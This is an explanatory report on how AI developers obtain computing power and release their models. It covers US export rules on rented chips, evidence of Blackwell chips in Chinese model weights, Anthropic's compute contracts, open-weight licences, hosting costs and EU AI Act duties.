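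Renting chips in another country was simpler, and it seemed to be legal. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, barred companies from shipping advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that its rules do not cover a company that only provides computing power, because the company ships nothing to the user.

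Chinese developers differ in where they get their computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips. Others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. DeepSeek and Zhipu have worked with the Chinese company Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips.

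### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4

Press reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* described the model as "not Nvidia-powered", while the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips. Before the release, an American official said the company had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre, but did not explain how the government knew. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek ha usato le GPU Blackwell aggirando il ban* places the data centre in Mongolia, probably meaning the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. China's foreign ministry replied that the country follows the rules on chip exports.

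The best technical evidence comes from the published weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed them in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (12 November 2026). Before training starts, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers. These depend on a starting value, called the seed, and on how many processor cores the chip has, because the cores share the work of writing them. One type of Blackwell chip has 148 cores and another 152.

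Training changes most of these numbers, but a few rows of weights stay almost unchanged. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts to find one that reproduced those rows. For V4-Flash, a Blackwell layout matched. He then ran the same steps on a real Blackwell chip, which reproduced 461 of the 469 rows he tested, 445 of them exactly. An older H100 could not reproduce them.

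The links DePue found between six Chinese models and Blackwell chips are very unlikely to be due to chance. With that many combinations, the strongest false match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result lies outside random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models is at least 49 sigma. His method also agreed with developers in all 24 cases where they had named their chips.

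The traces show which chips DeepSeek used to create the starting weights. DeepSeek could have moved the model to other chips afterwards, though that would be an odd way to begin an expensive run. The traces do not show where the chips were, since a Blackwell chip rented in Malaysia leaves the same trace as one smuggled into China. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, reports that DePue's public files did not yet include V4-Pro in mid-November and that no outside group had fully repeated his tests on physical chips.

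DePue estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, or about 3 to 5.5 million GPU-hours. The previous section's estimate of 8 to 18 million GPU-hours was for the slower H800.

The press reports are easier to reconcile under ChinaTalk's reading, which is that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and prepared it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* fits this reading, since it describes testing the company's method for speeding up mixture-of-experts models on both. DeepSeek may also have wanted to train on Ascend. ChinaTalk cites the Chinese news site 36Kr, whose sources blamed part of V4's delay on moving the training software to Ascend and reported a serious training failure in mid-2025.

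### What Huawei's chips can do

Chinese chips are good enough to run models but have trouble training them, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. A company running a model can divide requests among many small groups of chips and send a request elsewhere if one group fails.

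In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), calls this "full-parameter" post-training, meaning that the team adjusted all the model's weights. This is progress, but pretraining such a model from scratch on the same chips would be a much bigger step.

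There is some evidence that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on other specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in the model's weights.

Software holds Huawei back as well. Most AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and developers have to rewrite parts of them for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) looks at vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, whose Ascend version is a separate piece of software that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of vLLM's features, and these vary by release. DeepSeek now writes many of its core routines in TileLang, a language that should make them easier to move between makes of chip.

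Running a popular model can also take more chips than a company has. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many requests it could handle, and that prices would fall once Huawei delivered its Ascend 950 systems in large numbers later in the year. Moonshot had a similar problem in 2025, when it admitted Kimi K2 was very slow.

If a developer publishes its model's weights, a foreign hosting company with plenty of Nvidia chips can download the model and serve customers whom the developer could not serve itself. Mint describes these releases as a way around the hardware bans. However, the developer earns nothing directly from those customers and still has to find chips to train its next model.

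### The American rule on rented chips

A new BIS rule that closes most of the rental route took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its controls. The rule requires a licence anywhere in the world for advanced chips that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

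"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000 points. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, which would take about 14 months to pretrain V4-Pro at 35 per cent of their peak speed. A Chinese developer could still train a model of that size below the limit, but the model would be out of date by the time it was ready.

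The rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one, so a developer cannot avoid it by dividing a training run among several small sites. It also covers renting through a middleman. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner later starts renting them to a Chinese company. A supplier has to know who its customer's customers are, and a data centre's refusal to identify them counts as a warning sign. The rule has a narrow exception for systems that only recommend products or videos.

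Operators that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will consider each request separately. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a control on exports of certain model weights that BIS had stopped enforcing.

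The legal basis is open to question. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, which surprised much of the industry. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the bureau's earlier advice that its rules did not cover such services. BIS had supported a bill that would give it this power, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the text.

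Moonshot has the most to lose because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign suppliers. Sources told Reuters that the company usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign capacity. One of them expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027, according to the report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too, so a large European cluster would need a licence.

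Zhipu (Z.ai) is late releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. These reports come from unnamed sources, and Zhipu may have an interest in blaming the US government for the delay. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects limits on rented chips to affect large pretraining runs most. He expects the loss of rival models' answers to matter sooner, because it affects post-training.

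Chan thinks the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones will widen for now, but he expects the shift to domestic chips to make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year because it should become clear then whether Huawei's systems can keep a large training run going for months.

### DeepSeek turns to investors

DeepSeek became famous for a training run that would have cost $5.6 million in chip rental. Its founder's hedge fund funded the company for years. In 2026, DeepSeek raised about 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) from investors in two rounds.

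DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan and closed in late June. Liang Wenfeng, the founder, contributed about 20 billion of it, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Most outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. The exception was the state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights.

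DeepSeek's second funding round raised about 100 billion yuan. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the company register also lists two state-controlled telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. DeepSeek is still mostly a private company, but the Chinese state now has a direct interest in it. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reports that DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

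DeepSeek will spend much of the money on chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about fifteen times the number in the Alps supercomputer, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he expected the first Huawei training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. ChinaTalk reports that the company also wanted to train larger models and pay its researchers enough to stay, after several had left for rivals.

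Efficient methods let DeepSeek get close to the leaders with little money, but they did not remove the need for capital. Competitors can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods, and serving users takes chips even when the model is cheap. Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion, so DeepSeek remains much poorer than either.

### Contracts worth hundreds of billions

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus (form S-1) for selling shares to the public. In the first half of the year it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $16.3 billion in revenue. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 per cent of the compute bill went on serving paying customers and at least two thirds on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic says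 customers want more computing power than it has.

Contracts for future computing power are much larger. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September, which listed at least $518 billion over about a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the amounts:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161.2 billion | Not given | Only after a default |
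| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly, at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not given | Not given |

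Anthropic can hardly get out of its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which add up to about $414 billion, or 80 per cent of the total. The Google contract alone costs an average of $15 billion a year. The xAI deal is more flexible, but if xAI can also use the clause that makes it flexible, Anthropic could lose those chips within three months.

The public version of Anthropic's prospectus does not show the total value of its computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion, which includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. One reason the total has increased is the agreement with Elon Musk's companies, now worth up to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver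 everything. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, so its revenue would have to more than double to cover those deals alone.

Some of Anthropic's funding for computing equipment works like debt. Under an equipment lease, a supplier provides the machines and Anthropic pays for them over several years, whether or not it has enough customers. The company has also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Accounting rules record a loss when those shares become more valuable. Such losses on these notes and similar instruments account for $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts the operating loss, which excludes them, at $693 million. Anthropic's initial public offering could raise as much as $100 billion.

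Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and resell Claude while developing competing AI models. Amazon and Google are also investors. Anthropic warns in its draft prospectus that their interests may not match its own. It spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD so that it can shift some of that work if one supplier raises prices. It has also begun to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that other companies run for it.

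OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme, with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the American software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Google and Meta can pay for much of their building from advertising revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year. A week earlier, Meta had forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Both forecasts cover all the companies' data centres and offices, not only those for AI models.

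Having the money to build a data centre does not guarantee electricity for it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that problems with permits, lawsuits and equipment deliveries can delay a data centre's connection to the power grid, and that chips may run short, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Residents who oppose a nearby data centre have the most influence through permits and lawsuits. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting very large users.

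Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need and to use less power when demand is highest. It is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. Alps has fewer such problems. CSCS runs almost entirely on hydropower and cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano, but the 10,752 chips in Alps need far less power than the sites Anthropic is planning.

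### Who can interrupt the supply

| Source of chips | Who can interrupt it | How long it lasts | Capacity for answering users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer | The computing centre or the government that funds it | Months, under one grant | Usually little after training ends |
| Nvidia chips already in China | Hardly anyone, but replacements are hard to get | Until the chips wear out or become too slow | Competes with training |
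| Rented chips abroad | The US government, through the data-centre operator | As long as the contract, if BIS grants a licence | Uncertain after 17 February 2027 |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Huawei, or a shortage in its factories | Until the chips wear out | What the chips do best |
| Long-term private contracts | A supplier, if Anthropic defaults; delays in power or construction | Mostly five to ten years | At most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026 |

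A public project is most likely to be interrupted when its grant ends. CSCS gave Apertus an unusually large share of its machine, but other scientists also want to use the machine, and a new version of the model needs a new allocation. Frontier companies, by contrast, have contracts that last for years, and they have to keep paying even if a better chip appears or customers leave.

Chinese developers face the most sudden risk, because a foreign government can change the terms while a training run is in progress. A company that rents chips has about three months to find others, roughly as long as DeepSeek probably took to pretrain V4-Pro. Stockpiled chips are safer, but any used to serve customers are unavailable for training.

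National projects need few chips for inference, at least while they have few users. Apertus 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so its weights fit on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A canton or ministry can buy two chips and keep using the model after the supercomputer has returned to climate research. Serving millions of users would take many more chips, and neither the Dutch nor the Portuguese budget would cover much of the cost.

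## What each developer releases, and on what terms

Developers' terms range from publishing everything to serving only a few chosen organisations. The Swiss team published the weights of Apertus, so a canton can keep running the model on two chips of its own. Anthropic does not sell the weights of Claude Fable, so its customers cannot run that model themselves. Other developers fall in between.

| Model | Run it privately | Adapt it | Inspect the training data | Repeat the training | Keep using it if the developer objects |
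|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B, Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a supercomputer | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, within the licence; large hosts need a contract |
| GPT-NL | Yes, once TNO agrees | Yes | About 95 per cent of it | No | Depends on the licence |
| Claude Fable, GPT-6.2 | No | Only as the company allows | No | No | No |
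| Claude Mythos | No | Only as the company allows | No | No | No, and Anthropic chooses who starts |

### Publishing everything

OpenEuroLLM released the finished Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal, the release included the weights, training data, code and settings, training logs, test results and saved versions of the unfinished model. OpenEuroLLM had begun publishing these versions during training. It saved one every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. Each published version comes with the model's completions of four unfinished sentences in 36 languages, so researchers can follow how its Latvian, for example, improved.

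Public training data also lets publishers search for their own articles and testers check whether exam questions were in the training text. Others can also repeat the training, but this is expensive. Prelude needed roughly a twelfth of the computation of Apertus 70B, so renting chips to repeat its training might cost about $1 million if they worked as efficiently.

Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, propose a stricter definition of full openness, under which outsiders must be able to produce the weights from public sources using only public steps. A model built on another developer's weights fails if that developer kept its pretraining text secret, however well the later work is documented. GoTo's Indonesian model, which started from Google's Gemma, would fail. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's sources has to stop somewhere, and they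 accept widely used collections of web text as a starting point. They met their standard with a small model that sorts search results, using a handful of GPUs for most of the experiments.

Both Prelude and Apertus use the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change and sell either model, provided they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence is permanent, so the developers cannot withdraw it from a user who follows its terms.

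Prelude is open, but it only continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The consortium warns against using it as a chatbot without further work and plans an instruction-tuned version.

### Weights without the data

DeepSeek publishes V4's weights and code under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Separate terms apply to customers who use V4 through DeepSeek's own service.

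The model card for *DeepSeek-V4* adds a little to the technical report's account of the training text. DeepSeek used public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. A small part of the post-training examples may come from user input, which DeepSeek says it anonymises first. The card does not name the suppliers or give any amounts.

In August 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Pro with a new version, also under the MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Anyone who preferred the April version could keep their copy. This matters particularly to researchers, because a study's results are much harder to repeat if the company behind a closed model changes or retires it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models, partly so that others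 can repeat their results.

Moonshot attaches more conditions. Its Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 was the MIT text plus a rule that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the main addition, which applies to companies that sell access to models as a service. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

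The K3 licence defines this kind of business as one that gives customers meaningful control over a model's inputs, settings or training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. A law firm that runs K3 for its own lawyers pays nothing, and neither does a small software company that builds K3 into a program for checking contracts. Amazon would need a contract with Moonshot AI to offer K3 to its cloud customers.

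The $20 million limit counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call it "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot kept both conditions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in early November 2026, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

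A commenter in a 2025 forum discussion compared the K2 licence to Meta's terms for Llama, which included a "Built with Llama" label and a limit of 700 million monthly users.

People disagree about whether to call such models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses the term mainly for published weights. James Landay of Stanford, quoted in Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), insists that "open weight" is different, since outsiders may know nothing about the data. The licence matters too. Maffulli's *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025) raised K2's label rule on the mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight".

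### Weights on request

Users can run GPT-NL on their own machines, but they have to ask TNO for the weights. TNO can keep track of who has them only if recipients do not pass them on.

GPT-NL's first customers bought a research programme as well as the model. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), they pay for staff hours, the licence and an optional community fee. A TNO team installs the model on their premises and tests it for three to six months. One pilot tests whether GPT-NL improves Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use and which handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another compares GPT-NL with the commercial model behind HIP, a tool that helps officials write letters in plain language. The Netherlands Forensic Institute is training the model further on forensic data to help sort terabytes of evidence.

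These pilots are weak evidence of demand outside government, because the interior ministry financed three of the first five and the other two belonged to TNO and the forensic institute, which built the model. TNO had not yet set a price for the wider market. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) reports that TNO plans a hosted version after the broader release, which would suit organisations without their own chips.

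### Access without the weights

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI send text to a server and get an answer. They can use some of the strongest models in the world without buying chips or hiring engineers, but the company decides which version they get, what it costs and which requests it refuses. It can also end the service, as Fable's customers found when they suddenly lost access in June 2026.

Customers also have to trust the company with their text. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI may train on the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users unless they opt out, but on those of organisations with enterprise accounts only if they opt in. OpenAI keeps deleted prompts for 30 days. A researcher who downloads a model's weights can keep interview transcripts on a university computer.

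Anthropic offers Claude Mythos only to organisations it has selected, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The main difference from Fable for these customers is that Mythos refuses fewer requests in fields such as cybersecurity. Everyone else must rely on what Anthropic and a few outside testers publish about Mythos.

Like Google, OpenAI also publishes the weights of some less capable models, as Krywko points out.

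### From a download to a working model

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but few have enough memory to hold its weights, which would take up roughly 800 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The published files are somewhat larger because only the experts' weights are stored at four bits. DeepSeek splits the files into dozens of 13.9-gigabyte pieces. Downloading 800 gigabytes takes less than two hours at one gigabit per second.

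Ten 80-gigabyte chips would barely hold the weights, and each conversation needs additional memory. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the buyer would need two servers. At $30,000 per chip, the 16 chips alone would cost $480,000. The table shows the minimum for several models, counting only the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte chips |
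|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Prelude 9B | 9 billion | 2 | 18 GB | 1 |
| GPT-NL | 26 billion | 2 | 52 GB | 1 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 0.5 | 142 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 0.56 | 1,560 GB | 20 |

A small public body that wants to run its own model will therefore usually choose a small one, as the canton of Ticino did for its translation tool. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes how Artificialy, a local company, trained Apertus 8B further on translation examples and human feedback. In the company's own tests, this training raised the 8B model's score from 90 to 94 per cent, while the unmodified 70B model scored 92 per cent. The canton installed GPUs in its own data centre and planned a first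 test with about 100 employees. Staff could already use online translators such as DeepL, but had to remove any confidential details by hand.

Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, gave the open training data as another reason for choosing Apertus. He described it as "released for AI training", an overstatement, because the Swiss team used text from the open web unless a site had objected.

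### Who runs the models for everyone else

Researchers who publish a model often lack the staff and machines to run it for the public. In *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues argue that businesses and public institutions need a reliable service, but that research teams usually move on to the next project instead of building one. Most of these writers work for Amazon or Intel, which sell computing power, but the problem they describe is real.

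In July 2026, CSCS introduced a service that lets Swiss researchers with time on its supercomputer convert some of that time into credit for using models. CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service* gives a rate of 2.69 Swiss francs per hour for one of its computers. Each computer has four GPUs, so the rate is about 0.67 francs per GPU-hour, far below the $2 that commercial rental might cost. CSCS does not record the questions or the answers. Organisations without a project at the centre, such as town halls, cannot sign up, and CSCS warns users to expect interruptions.

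The service also runs models from Google, Alibaba and Z.ai. CSCS generally recommends Apertus, but its instructions for programming tools use Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash because the Swiss team did not design Apertus mainly for programming. CSCS removed the first Apertus models from the service in October 2026 and three others in November. Users who depended on them had to switch models or run the published weights elsewhere.

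The non-profit Public AI offers Apertus to anyone. For the launch in September 2025, it used 24 GPUs in Amazon's Zurich data centres, according to *Behind the scenes* (Jourdan, 2026). It planned to serve about 2,500 people at once, which required about $124,000 in computing credits for three months. If the chips ran around the clock, that is about $2.40 per GPU-hour, or roughly $500,000 a year. Public AI later moved the 8B model to ordinary Intel processors, which are cheaper and also run Spanish and other European public models. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their weights, at first offered Public AI's service to its own users for free.

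Commercial hosts also run popular open models. WATTBA's *Hetzner verhuurt open AI-modellen vanuit Europa, goedkoper dan de maker zelf* (2026) reports that the German company Hetzner has run four open models in its European data centres since 1 December and charges less for GLM 5.3 than its developer, Z.ai.

Moonshot needed such hosts. Three days after it unveiled K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough chips. Publishing the weights about a week later let other companies serve the people Moonshot had turned away. Kyle Chan told Krywko that this unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Graham and Xu add that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones.

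Moonshot is trying to earn money from these hosts through the K3 licence, and Graham and Xu expect it to take a share of the larger hosts' revenue. They also see a risk, because the US government was discussing ways to block Chinese open-weight models, and a contract with a Chinese company is easier to regulate than a free download. The analyst Wei Shen says in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* that an open model "is not a complete business model".

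### What prices leave out

| Model | Seller | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $2 | $10 |

When the K3 weights came out, seven companies already offered the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models through one account. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot.

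An office of 100 employees who each make 20 requests a day, 250 days a year, would make 500,000 requests a year. If an average request has 3,000 tokens and gets a 500-token answer, these would cost $5,500 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $22,000 with Fable. Renting chips around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost $35,000 a year for Apertus 70B, which needs two chips, and about $420,000 for K3, which needs 24. An office of this size would therefore run its own model for confidentiality or independence rather than to save money. This comparison changes if the office uses the model much more, or if several offices share one set of chips.

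Prices per token also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. The office's bill for Fable rises from $22,000 to $122,000 if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and a model with a lower price can cost more if it reasons at greater length. Prices don't show what a service costs to run either. Herald Business reports that Chinese companies charge so little that their losses grow with the number of users, and Stoltz and colleagues note that investors subsidise OpenAI's prices. The Chinese companies and OpenAI could raise their prices later.

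### What usage figures leave out

OpenRouter is a popular measure of model use because it publishes how many tokens its customers use. According to People's Daily, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there between 9 and 15 November 2026 and had led the ranking for 29 weeks in a row. That is about 17 trillion a day, while the newspaper puts China's total use at more than 500 trillion a day, so OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. It leaves out models bought directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and models run privately. Its customers can also switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. The Indian Express reports that US businesses account for 30 to 46 per cent of companies' use of Chinese open-weight models through such services, but cites only "recent data".

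Downloads don't show how many people use a model. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, more than one for every person on Earth. Many must be repeats, for instance when a program fetches the same files each time it starts on a new machine. A downloaded model may never be used, and a company may download a model once and serve a million people with it.

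The best evidence for Apertus is a list of known users. Besides Ticino, CSCS names Bajour, a Basel news site that runs the model in its own newsroom to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the starting points for a set of medical models. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot built in seven weeks by Current AI, an international partnership. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent comparison of open-weight models, partly because it could trace where the training data came from.

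The number of people who use Apertus is less clear. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users in its service's first week. Two months later, in the notes of its *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), it recorded 1,534 active users but called the number "not very reliable". Jourdan and colleagues later reported thousands of active users a day, but that figure includes users of the service's other models. None of these counts includes private copies, which the Swiss team cannot count because it does not ask people to register. TNO will know how many organisations have GPT-NL, because each one must ask TNO for it.

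## Which laws apply to which models

The licence a developer chooses affects its legal duties as well as its users' rights. In the EU, a developer that publishes a model under a free licence has less paperwork than one that sells access, unless the model took an unusually large amount of computation to train. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on AI developers, but these cover only companies that train models on a far larger scale than Apertus or GPT-NL.

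### Duties for every general-purpose model in the EU

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act does not say how large such a model has to be, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above this threshold, and another 126 that might be above it.

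GPT-NL, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, is above it, and so are Prelude 9B and Apertus. The rules cover any model on the EU market, including those from Switzerland and China. The developer has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs from text and data mining;
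- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The developer has to name the main datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text. A newspaper could find its website on the list, but could not tell which of its articles the developer used.

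State funding does not exempt a developer. But the Act applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free, so a group of universities could argue that it is only publishing research. The Commission gave this argument some support when it set the 10²³ threshold, because it disregarded several smaller models by academic groups and research non-profits as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. TNO could hardly use the argument for GPT-NL, since it sells licences. The Commission also treats copying a model onto a customer's own machines as placing it on the market, so TNO's pilots probably already count.

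The Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### What an open licence changes

Developers of open models do not have to write the technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model for free. They must also publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it. The Apache 2.0 licence of Apertus and Prelude meets these conditions, and so does DeepSeek's MIT licence. DeepSeek can still sell access to V4 through its own service, because people can also get the model for free.

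Kimi K3 does not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, and the European Commission lists separate commercial licences among the terms that rule out the exemption. Llama would not qualify either, because Meta's licence sets a limit of 700 million monthly users.

GPT-NL is not exempt either. TNO may check who its users are without losing the exemption, but it gives the model to researchers for free and charges companies, which the Commission counts as making money from the model. TNO therefore has to produce all the paperwork, although it paid the owners of its text or asked their permission, and has published about 95 per cent of that text. DeepSeek, which has published none of its training text, is exempt from two of the four duties.

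Open models still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

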